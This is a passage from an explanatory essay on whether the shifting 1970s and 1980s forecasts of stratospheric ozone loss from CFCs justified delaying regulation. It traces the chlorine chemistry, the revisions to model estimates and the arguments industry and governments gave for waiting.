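# Whether unstable forecasts of ozone loss justified delaying controls on CFCs

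## The decision regulators faced and the chemistry behind it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable industrial gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists first synthesised them in 1928 as a refrigerator coolant, and industry later used them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and cleaning solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of air between roughly 15 and 50 kilometres, release chlorine there, and destroy part of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured such a loss, but by 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a forecast from the National Academy of Sciences that releases at the 1977 rate would eventually remove about a sixth of the ozone. The agency had to choose between restricting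 a useful family of chemicals based on a calculation and waiting for more stable forecasts.

In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (spring 1981), the Stanford law professor Robert Rabin reported that the chemical industry wanted no action until instruments had detected significant depletion. He noted that total emissions might already have passed the level of tolerable risk by then. A federal task force had considered the same problem in 1975. According to *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, John Schulz's 1975 review of the task force's report for environmental lawyers, its members reasoned that because decades separate the release of the gases from the harm, a large impact may already have occurred when the effects become measurable, and the effects will continue for years after the releases stop. They concluded that once there was "reasonable assurance" of the predicted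 effects, a decision maker should treat them as if they were already happening. But they also urged great caution in reacting to "relatively unsupported hypotheses", so the case for early controls depended largely on how well supported the hypothesis of ozone loss was.

### The ozone layer and the uses of CFCs

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), while ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006), a review by one of the field's founders, gives its average concentration as only three molecules in every ten million molecules of air, with about 90% of the ozone between 10 and 50 kilometres up. Ozone forms when energetic ultraviolet light splits an O₂ molecule and each freed atom joins another O₂. Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light and splits, but the loose atom usually joins an O₂ at once, which re-forms the ozone and turns the light's energy into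 heat.

Together, O₂ and O₃ keep all sunlight with wavelengths below 290 nanometres from reaching the ground. Some light between 290 and 320 nanometres (UV-B) gets through, and more does so when the ozone column, meaning all the ozone above a given point, is thinner. According to Rabin's summary, the Academy estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause about 4% more non-melanoma skin cancer, which is disfiguring but seldom fatal. At the forecast loss, that meant several hundred thousand extra cases in the United States alone. The link to melanoma, which is often fatal, was less clear, and Rabin called the evidence on crops and sea life far from conclusive.

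Controls would restrict CFCs, which many industries liked because they do not burn, poison people or corrode what they touch. By Rowland's account, demand grew by 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, a roughly elevenfold increase. Spray cans accounted for more than half of US consumption in the mid-1970s, according to a later rule on non-essential products (EPA 1993). The rest was used to make foam for car seats, mattresses and egg cartons, to insulate walls, to cool refrigerators and cars, and to clean electronics firms' circuit boards.

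CFCs were easier to regulate in spray cans than in the other uses, since a hair spray works with another propellant or a mechanical pump. The Rand Corporation, a research institute that studied the economics for EPA, found that technical standards could not reduce CFC emissions from car air conditioners and building insulation with the technology of 1980.

### The 1974 argument

Molina and Rowland began by asking where CFCs go after they are released. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CCl₃F, one of the two most common CFCs, in every air sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971. The amount in the atmosphere was comparable to all that industry had ever produced, so most of the gas had evidently escaped and little of it had broken down.

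Rowland describes how the two of them considered the ways the lower atmosphere normally removes a gas. Coloured gases such as chlorine absorb visible sunlight and break down in about an hour. Soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride dissolve in raindrops and wash out within a few months. Almost any compound with a carbon–hydrogen bond reacts with hydroxyl (HO), a fragment of a water molecule that oxidises much of what people and plants emit. None of these processes removes CFCs, which are transparent to the light that reaches low altitudes, hardly dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen. The stability that made them safe to use in kitchens therefore also lets them last long enough to rise into the upper atmosphere.

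Most CFC molecules take decades to rise to around 30 kilometres. More than 98% of the atmosphere lies below this height, including most of the oxygen and ozone that shield CFCs from the most energetic ultraviolet light. At this height, ultraviolet light with wavelengths shorter than 230 nanometres reaches the molecules and breaks off a chlorine atom.

What the chlorine does next is the core of the hypothesis. It reacts in two steps:

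Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming another O₂ molecule and releasing the chlorine atom to repeat the process. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2 O₂, which removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed another ozone molecule. This catalytic cycle explains how a gas present in parts per billion could matter to the ozone layer.

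The cycle pauses when a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. But a chlorine atom at this height is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, so on average it destroys about a thousand ozone molecules first. Hydroxyl later reacts with the hydrogen chloride and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone.

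Other reactions compete with the second step. If chlorine monoxide reacts with nitric oxide (NO) before it reacts with an oxygen atom, the products are chlorine and nitrogen dioxide. Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom forms a new ozone molecule, so there is no net loss of ozone. Chlorine monoxide can also combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which stores the chlorine harmlessly until sunlight breaks it up. The amount of ozone lost depends on how often each reaction happens, and therefore on reaction rates that scientists have to measure in a laboratory, at temperatures and pressures like those of the stratosphere.

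Molina and Rowland then projected what would happen if CFC emissions stayed at their 1972 level into the middle of the twenty-first century. In their projection, the gases built up to several parts per billion. Between 35 and 40 kilometres, the chlorine cycle came to destroy at least as much ozone as the natural cycles did, and total ozone at equilibrium fell by 10% or more. They considered only reactions between gases, and acknowledged that chemists knew essentially nothing about reactions of chlorine on the surfaces of stratospheric particles.

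According to Schulz, atmospheric sampling had confirmed all but two steps of the hypothesis by the middle of 1975. It had not yet shown that ultraviolet light splits CFCs in the stratosphere, or that substantial amounts of ozone disappear as a result, though laboratory evidence supported both. This was respectable progress for a one-year-old hypothesis, but regulators cared most about the two steps that remained unconfirmed.

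### What a steady-state forecast means

The dispute centred on steady-state depletion. To calculate it, a modeller fixes the yearly release of CFCs and runs the model until the atmosphere stops changing, which happens when sunlight destroys the gases as fast as factories and leaking appliances release them. The modeller then compares the ozone column with its starting value. In late 1979 the Academy estimated a loss of 16.5%, with releases held at their 1977 level.

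The Academy's estimate of a 16.5% ozone loss applied to the eventual steady state rather than to a particular year. Because the gases last for decades or longer, the Academy expected the atmosphere to take 35 years to get halfway there, with a loss of about 8% around 2014 and the remainder over the following generations. Anyone who took 16.5% as a forecast for, say, 1990 would have wrongly concluded from that year's measurements that the theory had failed. Public statements made this mistake easy. Barbara Blum (1980), in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, told delegates in Oslo, as EPA's deputy administrator, that emissions at the 1977 level would most likely lead to a 16% reduction in ozone. This was accurate, but she did not say when the reduction would occur.

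The 16.5% figure also assumes a rate of release that few people expected to hold. Rand projected that US production would grow 7% a year, and industry data pointed to about 9% abroad. Rabin reports that when EPA assumed emissions would grow until 1990 and then stay constant, the eventual loss rose to 32%. If the United States alone immediately cut its emissions by 70%, the loss fell only to 26%, because the country accounted for about a third of the world's releases. The three estimates use much the same chemistry but assume different emissions.

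A fixed rate is still useful because, as long as modellers keep using the same one, changes in the steady-state figure between assessments reflect changes in the science, not in the market for refrigerators.

### Two ways for a forecast to be wrong

A model can include the right processes but use the wrong numbers for them, which is called parameter uncertainty. The Academy's estimate soon became an example. New laboratory data on reaction rates, presented at a European Commission workshop in Brussels in January 1981, suggested that the steady-state loss at 1977 emissions was nearer 10% than 16.5%. Rabin gave the revision a footnote, which was perhaps about right, since the new figure was well within the Academy's 95% confidence range of 5% to 28%.

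Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of reactions is complete. Rowland recalls that at a symposium in Heidelberg in 1969, the atmospheric scientist Hans Dütsch described the chemistry of the stratosphere with 17 reactions among eight substances, all made of hydrogen and oxygen, and said these were the only important reactions there. Within five years, other chemists had shown that compounds of nitrogen and chlorine mattered too. Better measurements of Dütsch's 17 reaction rates could not have revealed the missing reactions, and an error range computed by varying those rates would not have included their effects.

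The chlorine models of the 1970s could fail in the same way, because Molina and Rowland had left out particle reactions that later proved central to the ozone hole over Antarctica. Nobody could have known in 1980 whether a missing reaction would tie up chlorine, making the true loss smaller than forecast, or free it, making the loss larger. Suspecting that a model is incomplete is therefore not, by itself, a reason to favour either delay or action.

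### The decisions in order

- March 1978: EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. The ban took effect in stages, which EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) sets out. Producers had to stop making the gas for most sprays in October 1978, spray makers had to stop using it that December, and shipments between states ended in April 1979. The measure removed nearly half of US consumption, on the later estimate of EPA.
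- October 1980: EPA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a formal announcement that it was considering further rules. The agency weighed waiting, a halt to growth, and substantial cuts. It proposed to freeze production for the time being and to cut it later if other producing countries did the same.
- March 1985: governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for research and the exchange of information. According to a timeline from NJIT, the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the negotiators failed to agree on worldwide controls of CFCs.
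- September 1987: the United States and 23 other nations, in the count of EPA (1987), signed the Montreal Protocol. It committed them to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.
- June 1990: meeting in London, the parties to the Protocol replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000.
- November 1992: in Copenhagen they brought the phase-out forward to 1 January 1996.

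The dates and terms of the last three entries follow EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), which has no entries between March 1978 and September 1987. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* describes the July 1981 hearings in Washington as highly critical of the October 1980 notice. EPA's *The progress of regulations to protect stratospheric ozone* (1982), a report to Congress, conceded that growth in the remaining uses might eventually cancel what the spray-can ban had achieved, and made any further step conditional on more research into the science, the available technology and the costs.

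## Reading the forecasts to see what moved and what held

Between 1976 and 1985 the official estimate of steady-state depletion more than doubled, fell by about four-fifths, and then more than doubled again. According to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, the National Academy of Sciences' best estimate in 1976 was about 7%, within a range of 2% to 20%, if releases stayed at the 1973 rate. The loss would start at about 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after 50 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives the same estimate as 7.5%.

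By November 1978, a committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had forecast a 15% loss of ozone. UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980) records that the committee kept that figure a year later, after considering the Academy's new report. The Academy's forecast was now 16.5%.

Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues give the fullest account of the later years in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). They quote WMO's figure from 1981 and the Academy's from 1984. They also had each of six groups run the same cases through its own one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and represents all its movement as vertical mixing. *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the draft result as a loss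 of 4.9% to 9.4%, the lowest and highest figures from the six models.

| Date | Body | Releases held at | Best estimate | Range | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy | 1973 rate | 7–7.5% | 2–20% | Resources; Jacobs |
| Nov 1979 | UNEP committee | 1977 rate | 15% | – | UNEP |
| Late 1979 | National Academy | 1977 rate | 16.5% | 5–28% | Rabin |
| Jan 1981 | European Commission workshop | 1977 rate | 10% | – | Rabin |
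| 1981 | WMO | constant rate | – | 5–9% | Johnston and colleagues |
| Mar 1982 | National Academy | constant rate | – | 5–9% | NJIT |
| 1984 | National Academy | constant rate | – | 2–4% | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1985 | WMO, one-dimensional models | 1980 rate | – | 4.9–9.4% | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1985 | WMO, two-dimensional models | 1980 rate | 9% | – | Johnston and colleagues |

The Academy's range of 5% to 28% is a 95% confidence range, while the 1985 range is only the spread between models that used identical reaction rates.

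These comparisons use the midpoints of the ranges, which are 7% for 5–9% and 3% for 2–4%. The widest gap is between the two 1979 figures and the 1984 midpoint, which they exceed by a factor of five or more. The workshop's 10% and the two-dimensional models' 9% are each about three times the 1984 midpoint. Every other pair is closer. The Academy's 1979 figure is 2.2 times its 1976 figure and 2.4 times its 1982 midpoint, and the estimates of 1976, 1982 and 1985 are practically the same.

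### Why the numbers moved

The releases assumed in the assessments differed too little to matter much. UNEP reports that yearly releases of the two main CFCs fell from 741,000 tonnes in 1974 to 624,500 tonnes in 1978. The 1985 comparison assumed 742,000 tonnes for 1980, about a fifth more than in 1978. In the 1979 models, ozone loss was proportional to releases, so a fifth more CFC would have raised a 15% loss to about 18%. The 1985 models therefore probably assumed more CFC than the 1979 models, but still forecast roughly half the loss.

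A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California provides a cleaner comparison, because it repeated the calculation about once a year with the best chemistry of the day and always assumed releases at the 1974 rate. Johnston and colleagues recount that the group calculated an eventual ozone loss of 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. Changes in CFC use account for none of the nearly fourfold drop from 1979 to 1981, since the assumed releases stayed the same.

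Most of the change in the forecasts came from a few reactions that do not involve chlorine. Johnston and colleagues trace it largely to revised rates for reactions of hydrogen compounds, which determine how much hydroxyl the models contain at around 25 kilometres. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. It also converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, leaving less nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. A model with more hydroxyl therefore keeps more of its chlorine active and predicts more ozone loss from the same amount of CFCs.

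The Livermore group's other standard calculation, for a hypothetical fleet of high-flying supersonic aircraft, supports this diagnosis. The aircraft's exhaust adds nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere. These also destroy ozone, but hydroxyl converts them into less reactive compounds, so extra hydroxyl in the model should make the aircraft look less harmful and CFCs more harmful. In 1978 the fleet appeared to increase ozone by 4%, but by 1981, when the estimate of ozone loss from CFCs had fallen sharply, it appeared to reduce ozone by 7%. From 1977 onwards the two results moved in opposite directions, as they would if both depended on the same poorly known quantity. Johnston and colleagues therefore asked for measurements of hydroxyl between 20 and 30 kilometres.

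The individual revisions have these causes:

- 1976 to 1979, up from about 7% to 16.5%: new rates for the hydrogen reactions raised the calculated hydroxyl and with it the active share of the chlorine.
- 1979 to January 1981, down to about 10%: the Brussels workshop received new laboratory rates, which reduced the loss.
- 1981 to 1982, down to 5–9%: further revisions to the hydrogen reactions lowered the calculated hydroxyl again.
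- 1982 to 1984, down to 2–4%: more accurate rates again happened to reduce the loss, which the Los Angeles Times put down to "sheer coincidence".
- 1984 to 1985, up to about 5–9%: small changes in several rate constants increased the calculated effect.

The 1984 fall is the least well explained of these. Between 1981 and 1984, the Livermore figure fell by only one percentage point, while the official midpoint fell from 7% to 3%. Part of the official drop may reflect the Academy's choice of models, or how it summarised them, more than any discovery about the stratosphere.

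These revisions mostly reflected parameter uncertainty, but Johnston and colleagues say that some of the variation since 1974 came from reactions that modellers had overlooked and later added. In either case, agreement between modelling groups gave little protection against later revision. Physics Today reported in 1975 that the groups' results agreed within a factor of about two, yet one laboratory's figure later changed twice in four years by more than that factor. A new measurement of a reaction rate changes the results of every model that uses that rate.

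### The swings against the stated ranges

A change in a forecast does not discredit it if the forecasters said it might change. The Academy gave that warning in 1979. The National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979), the source of the 16.5% figure, has two appendices on uncertainty and gives a range of 5% to 28%. The 1982 range of 5% to 9% fits at the bottom of that range, and the 1984 range of 2% to 4% falls below it.

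This alone does not show that the 1979 range was wrong. The range was meant to contain the true loss, not later committees' estimates, and the 1985 estimates fell inside it or missed it by no more than a rounding error. But Johnston and colleagues found that the 1979 analysis understated the uncertainty. It allowed for error in the reaction rates but not for error in how those rates change with temperature, and the lower stratosphere is some 70°C colder than a laboratory.

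The 1979 analysis greatly understated the uncertainty. For twenty reactions together, it gave an uncertainty factor of 1.72 at two standard deviations (roughly 95% confidence), meaning the true loss might be 1.72 times larger or smaller than the estimate. When Johnston and colleagues included the temperature term, just nine reactions produced a factor of 1.84 at one standard deviation, which becomes 1.84 × 1.84, or about 3.4, at two. Around an estimate of 16.5%, the old factor gives a range of about 10% to 28%, and the new one gives about 5% to 56%. The comparison is rough, because the 1985 factor belongs to a case with more chlorine, methane and nitrous oxide. But it suggests that even a properly widened range would have narrowly missed the 1984 figure, and that most of what the old range left out was larger losses.

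The Academy's earlier range, 2% to 20% in 1976, did better. It contains every best estimate in the table, including the 16.5% of 1979, and the whole of the 1984 range, so it would have needed no correction for nine years. Between 1976 and 1979 the Academy more than doubled its central figure and raised its lower limit from 2% to 5%, using rates that laboratories revised again within about a year. But the 1976 range was so wide that its ends imply quite different policies.

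Jacobs reports that a British government study at the time considered the understanding of ozone depletion too limited for such precise estimates to mean much. On the exact percentage, that judgement has held up better than the Academy's. The UNEP committee was more confident. It noted that attempts to find new reactions, or gross errors in the rates, had failed to overturn the predictions, and it held that the chance of finding any "decreases with time". Fourteen months later, the Brussels workshop received rates that cut the Academy's figure by more than a third.

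By 1985 modellers had a better way to estimate the uncertainty, called a Monte Carlo calculation. They drew each reaction rate at random from within its experimental error, ran the model with those rates, and repeated this hundreds of times. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass, whose work Johnston and colleagues describe, ran a NASA model 329 times this way, with CFC releases at the 1985 rate. The average ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so a loss below 1% and a loss near 12% were both quite possible.

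Their distribution was lopsided, with a long tail of large losses, and its most probable value lay between 2% and 3%, less than half the mean. Two committees could therefore have published figures more than twofold apart from the same results, if one reported the most probable value and the other reported the mean. The mean is usually the better guide for a regulator because it reflects the large losses in the tail, where most of the harm would occur.

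Stolarski and Douglass then discarded every run that failed to reproduce the measured amounts of nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and chlorine monoxide at 25 kilometres. The remaining 125 runs gave an average loss of 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, for releases at the 1980 rate. Johnston and colleagues thought the method very promising, and the result is the best evidence that the low estimates of 1984 were not an accident. But it came from a one-dimensional model, and it was unclear which latitude and season such a model should be compared with when checking it against measurements.

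They themselves put the recognised uncertainties at a factor of four, perhaps more. They wrote that nobody should be surprised if a loss of 7% calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% in 1988. They also said they could not quantify the uncertainty from unknown species and reactions.

### What held while the column estimate moved

These revisions left three parts of the case unchanged, the first of which was the catalytic cycle. By 1985 Johnston and colleagues could treat it as established that sunlight breaks up the gases, which was still unconfirmed in 1975, and that the freed chlorine helps destroy ozone. The revisions to the hydrogen chemistry had changed only how much of the chlorine was free to take part in the cycle, not either of the cycle's reactions.

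The second was the build-up of the gases. Measurements over 15 years showed CFCs rising faster than any other trace gas that scientists were tracking, and by about 1980 the two main ones had reached 170 and 285 parts per trillion. According to a National Academies chapter on halocarbons, the total kept growing because the average CFC molecule had been in the air for only 10 to 12 years, while the estimated mean life was 75 years for CCl₃F and longer for most of the others. About 90% of all the molecules emitted were therefore still there. In the 1985 models, total chlorine in the stratosphere had doubled from about 1.3 parts per billion in 1965 to 2.7.

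The third was a large calculated loss of ozone near 40 kilometres, where the chlorine cycle is most effective. For releases at the 1980 rate, the six models of 1985 gave losses there of between 56% and 81%. The four that calculated the case with fixed temperatures gave nearly the same loss, 62% to 64%. One of these was the model of DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs. It gave the smallest loss of total ozone in the comparison, 4.9%, but still gave a loss of 62% at 40 kilometres.

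This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Johnston and colleagues had asked every group to use the same reaction rates. If those rates were wrong, all the models would be wrong together. A Monte Carlo study with the Livermore model avoided this problem by varying the rates. In 98 paired runs with chlorine at 15 ppb and extra methane and nitrous oxide, the loss at 40 kilometres was about 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The loss of total ozone was 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The standard deviation was therefore about an eighth of the estimated loss at 40 kilometres, but three-quarters of the estimated loss of total ozone.

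Two outputs of one model can differ this much in reliability because the ozone column is the sum of changes that partly cancel. When chlorine removes ozone high up, more ultraviolet light reaches the air below, where it splits oxygen molecules and forms new ozone, an effect modellers call self-healing. Chlorine also ties up some of the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise destroy ozone at middle heights. The models therefore show heavy losses high up and small gains lower down, where most of the ozone is.

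The Los Angeles Times reported a scenario from Donald Wuebbles of the Livermore group in which the ozone column fell by only 2%, the net result of a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain lower down. These figures imply that the upper region holds about 30% of the ozone, so it loses 9% of the total (0.3 × 30) while the lower region gains 7% (0.7 × 10). If the chemistry of the lower region is slightly wrong and the gain there is 12%, the column loses only 0.6%. If the gain is 8%, the column loses 3.4%. The second loss is almost six times the first, although the 30% loss above is the same in both cases. Frederick Kaufman, Johnston's co-chairman on the WMO chapter, whom the newspaper calls Herbert Kaufman, described the column forecast as "a precarious balance".

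This largely explains the record of the previous decade. The revisions to hydroxyl chemistry changed the results for the lower and middle stratosphere, where most of the ozone is and where the opposing effects nearly cancel. The forecast of total ozone loss could therefore swing from 19% to 5% while the account of what chlorine does at 40 kilometres stayed much the same.

The forecast of ozone loss near 40 kilometres was stable, but human health depends more on the total column, because ozone at every height helps shield people from ultraviolet light. The National Academies complained that research had focused too narrowly on the column and neglected shifts of ozone between heights and latitudes, which might affect the climate. That possible effect was a reason apart from skin cancer to care about the loss at 40 kilometres, but nobody had worked out how large it was.

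The loss had also still only been calculated, not measured. UNEP noted in 1979 that the models implied a loss of about 2% of total ozone to date, which was too small for the monitoring network to detect, since the smallest trend it could pick up was 3% to 6%. Measurements of other gases mostly agreed with the models. The committee admitted that the exceptions, which included one of ten measurements of chlorine monoxide, disturbed some scientists.

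### The core under rising methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide

All the official estimates so far are for an atmosphere in which only CFCs change. In the real atmosphere, carbon dioxide was also increasing, as were methane (about 1% a year) and nitrous oxide (about 0.25% a year). The European Commission (1980) had noted that other human activities seemed to reduce the depletion from CFCs appreciably. The 1985 comparison tested this properly.

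Besides tying up chlorine, methane helps to form ozone at low altitudes. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrous oxide lowers ozone because it is the main source of the nitrogen oxides that destroy it. According to Johnston and colleagues, doubling carbon dioxide alone raised total ozone by 1.2% to 3.5%, doubling methane alone raised it by 0.3% to 2.9%, and a 20% increase in nitrous oxide lowered it by 1.1% to 2.6%.

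Three of the models, from Livermore, the Belgian Institute for Aeronomy and the Max Planck Institute in Mainz, ran every combination with temperatures free to respond. Each cell in the table gives the change in total ozone, followed in brackets by the change at 40 kilometres, both relative to an atmosphere without CFCs. Releases at the 1980 rate would eventually produce roughly 8 ppb of chlorine, and releases at twice that rate roughly 15 ppb.

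| Case at steady state | Livermore | Belgian Institute | Max Planck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ppb chlorine only | −5.7% (−50%) | −4.1% (−67%) | −9.1% (−57%) |
| 8 ppb, methane doubled, nitrous oxide up 20% | −2.8% (−45%) | −2.3% (−62%) | −6.0% (−50%) |
| The same, with carbon dioxide doubled | +0.2% (−35%) | 0.0% (−55%) | −5.2% (−45%) |
| 15 ppb chlorine only | −12.4% (−68%) | −8.8% (−83%) | −22.0% (−76%) |
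| 15 ppb, methane doubled, nitrous oxide up 20% | −7.2% (−64%) | −5.6% (−81%) | −13.7% (−71%) |
| The same, with carbon dioxide doubled | −4.6% (−58%) | −3.5% (−78%) | −13.6% (−67%) |

The third row gives the least support for regulation. With all the gases rising and chlorine at 8 ppb, total ozone did not fall in two of the three models. In the Livermore model it rose slightly, although ozone at 40 kilometres fell by more than a third. If the other gases were going to rise anyway, the 1980 rate of release looked nearly harmless by the measure governments had been using.

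There are several reasons not to rely heavily on that row. It shows that other pollution might make up for the ozone CFCs destroyed, not that CFCs had stopped destroying it. With the same extra methane and carbon dioxide but no CFCs, the models would have had more ozone than before, so CFCs were still reducing the total. A government that counted on the offset was also counting on half a century or more of growth in carbon dioxide and methane, whose effects on the climate were a separate concern. Johnston and colleagues could not explain why methane was rising, and they expected future levels of these gases to become the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

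The row also gives a global average from a one-dimensional model, which cannot show where the losses fall. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude to height, gave a global loss of about 9% at the 1980 rate when only chlorine changed, with losses of about 4% in the tropics, 9% in temperate regions and 14% near the poles. One of them, which Joanna Haigh published in 1984, still showed large losses at high latitudes when carbon dioxide also rose. Johnston and colleagues warned that the temperate zone might lose a significant amount of ozone even if the world average rose. Most CFC users lived there, as did most of the fair-skinned people at greatest risk of skin cancer.

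The offset also failed once chlorine rose further. In all six models, with extra methane and nitrous oxide, the ozone loss was more than twice as large at 15 ppb of chlorine as at 8 ppb. With carbon dioxide added, the two models that had shown no loss at 8 ppb showed losses of 3.5% and 4.6% at 15 ppb, and the Max Planck model showed a loss of 13.6%. Twice the 1980 rate was plausible, because production doubles in about ten years at the 7% annual growth that Rand had projected for the United States. In a Livermore run where releases grew by only 3% a year and the other gases also rose, the ozone column had fallen by 10% after 70 years and was still falling quickly. The effect over the same period was small when releases stayed constant or grew by 1.5% a year.

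A further danger, on which the models disagreed, was that ozone loss would accelerate at high chlorine levels. In several one-dimensional models, the loss grew faster than the chlorine did. With chlorine as the only change, the Harvard model lost 2.9% of its ozone at 8 ppb and 17.8% at 15 ppb, a sixfold increase for roughly a doubling of the added chlorine. The likely reason is that nitrogen compounds keep much of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere inactive, but cannot do so once chlorine outnumbers them. In DuPont's model, 18 ppb of chlorine removed 4.5% of the ozone column with nitrogen compounds at 31 ppb, and 45% with them at 13 ppb. The two-dimensional models found a nearly proportional response over the same range as the Harvard runs, and only one, which went as far as 21 ppb, showed the same acceleration. A prudent reader would have treated a sharp worsening at high chlorine as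 possible but not established.

For small additions of chlorine, even the sign of the effect was in some doubt for a few years. In 1983 Ralph Cicerone and colleagues found that adding less than about 4 ppb of chlorine hardly changed total ozone in their model. Others could not reproduce the result, and all the models in the 1985 comparison gave a roughly proportional loss for small additions.

The mechanism and direction of ozone loss held across the forecasts. Chlorine from CFCs was accumulating, it destroyed ozone heavily near 40 kilometres under every assumption the modellers tried, and raising it from 8 to 15 ppb reduced the ozone column in every model that ran both cases. The size of the column loss was less certain. At the 1980 rate of release, it was between 5% and 9% if nothing else changed, and possibly nothing if other gases rose as well. At the Academy's ratio of 4% more non-melanoma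 skin cancer for each 1% of ozone lost, the increase in cancer would be anywhere from zero to nearly 40%. In 1985 an official could be confident that doubling CFC releases would make ozone loss worse, but could not say how many cases of cancer a freeze would prevent.

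## Testing the reasons given for waiting

Officials who could not say how many cancers a freeze would prevent had a respectable reason to hold off. Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, manufacturers, the National Academy of Sciences and the British government all advised some form of delay. Their case rests on five premises:

- The forecasts changed too often for anyone to set a target by them.
- Nobody had measured any loss of ozone.
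- The harm would build up slowly, so a few years of research would cost little.
- The remaining uses of CFCs were valuable and hard to replace.
- One country acting alone would achieve little.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, used most of these reasons in a statement of September 1986 to explain why it had opposed further rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The company had expected depletion to be gradual and scientists to answer the open questions fairly soon, so it thought there was time to find out before anyone came to harm. World production was not growing, and measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years.

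DuPont's earlier statements were less careful. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies, quotes DuPont vice president Raymond McCarthy telling Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative". But in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, quoted in Greenpeace's hostile profile *Du Pont*, the company said it was prepared to stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Much of the argument over the next 13 years was about what would count as such evidence.

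### Unstable forecasts

The British government's report of 1979 made the most careful version of this argument, without relying on lower figures. The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), a paper for the European Community's member governments, records that three British models gave losses of 11%, 13% and 16%, against the Academy's 16.5%. In November 1979 a British minister told Parliament that the British and American reports agreed reasonably well in their estimates but differed on how much confidence to place in them (Hansard, 1979).

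The British scientists distrusted one-dimensional models. Such models cannot reproduce sudden warmings of the stratosphere or the large waves that disturb it, and they need an assumed rate of vertical mixing, which nobody knew well. Changing that assumption moved the result of one model, from the Harwell laboratory, between 6% and 22%.

They also objected to expressing ozone loss as a single global percentage. They calculated that ozone would fall most at high latitudes in winter, when weak sunlight makes a given loss less harmful. In their calculations, a 13% loss raised the world's dose of sunburning ultraviolet light by only 12%, whereas the Academy expected a 16% loss to raise the damaging dose at middle latitudes by 44%.

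This was a valid criticism of the Academy's precision, and the two-dimensional models of 1985 later supported the point about latitude. But the Harwell range extends both above and below the Academy's figure. A government that can't tell whether the loss will be 6% or 22% has good reason not to set an exact target, but that uncertainty doesn't justify planning for 6%.

A regulator could also act without an exact target. Rabin thought it would take some boldness to declare 2% the right level of depletion rather than 5% or 8%, but he pointed out that EPA's proposed freeze did not require choosing a level. The Academy had drawn a similar distinction in the National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976). According to Resources, the Academy wrote that nobody could yet specify the timing or severity of controls, but that selective regulation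 was "almost certain to be necessary at some time".

DuPont eventually treated the same uncertainty as a reason for controls. In 1986 it wrote that science could not define a safe rate of growth for CFC emissions and might not do so for decades, so it would be prudent to limit them worldwide.

Some opponents of controls relied on the forecasts when they were low and dismissed them when they were high. But forecasts too unstable to justify controls are also too unstable to justify inaction. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, a 1976 talk to the perfume trade, the DuPont researcher Richard Ward expected newly discovered chemistry to reduce the calculated loss still further. Three years later the Academy more than doubled its figure. In *Risks, Costs, and Benefits of Fluorocarbon Regulation*, a review of a 1980 study, the economist Martin Bailey argued that new laboratory data had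 cut the predicted eventual loss to about zero and that regulation would do more harm than good. The lowest official estimate, made in 1984, was 2% to 4%. Pielke recalls in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that some members of Congress used the Academy's lower forecast of 1982 to argue against regulation.

### No measured loss

DuPont correctly said in 1979 that nobody had detected ozone depletion. Whether this counted against the theory depends on how small a loss the instruments could have detected.

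Ozone varies a great deal naturally. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) put the daily variation at middle latitudes at 25% in either direction. Averaging over many days and places removes most of this variation, but slower swings remain. *Resources* put natural fluctuations at up to 5% either way, ten times the 0.5% loss that the Academy in 1976 attributed to past releases.

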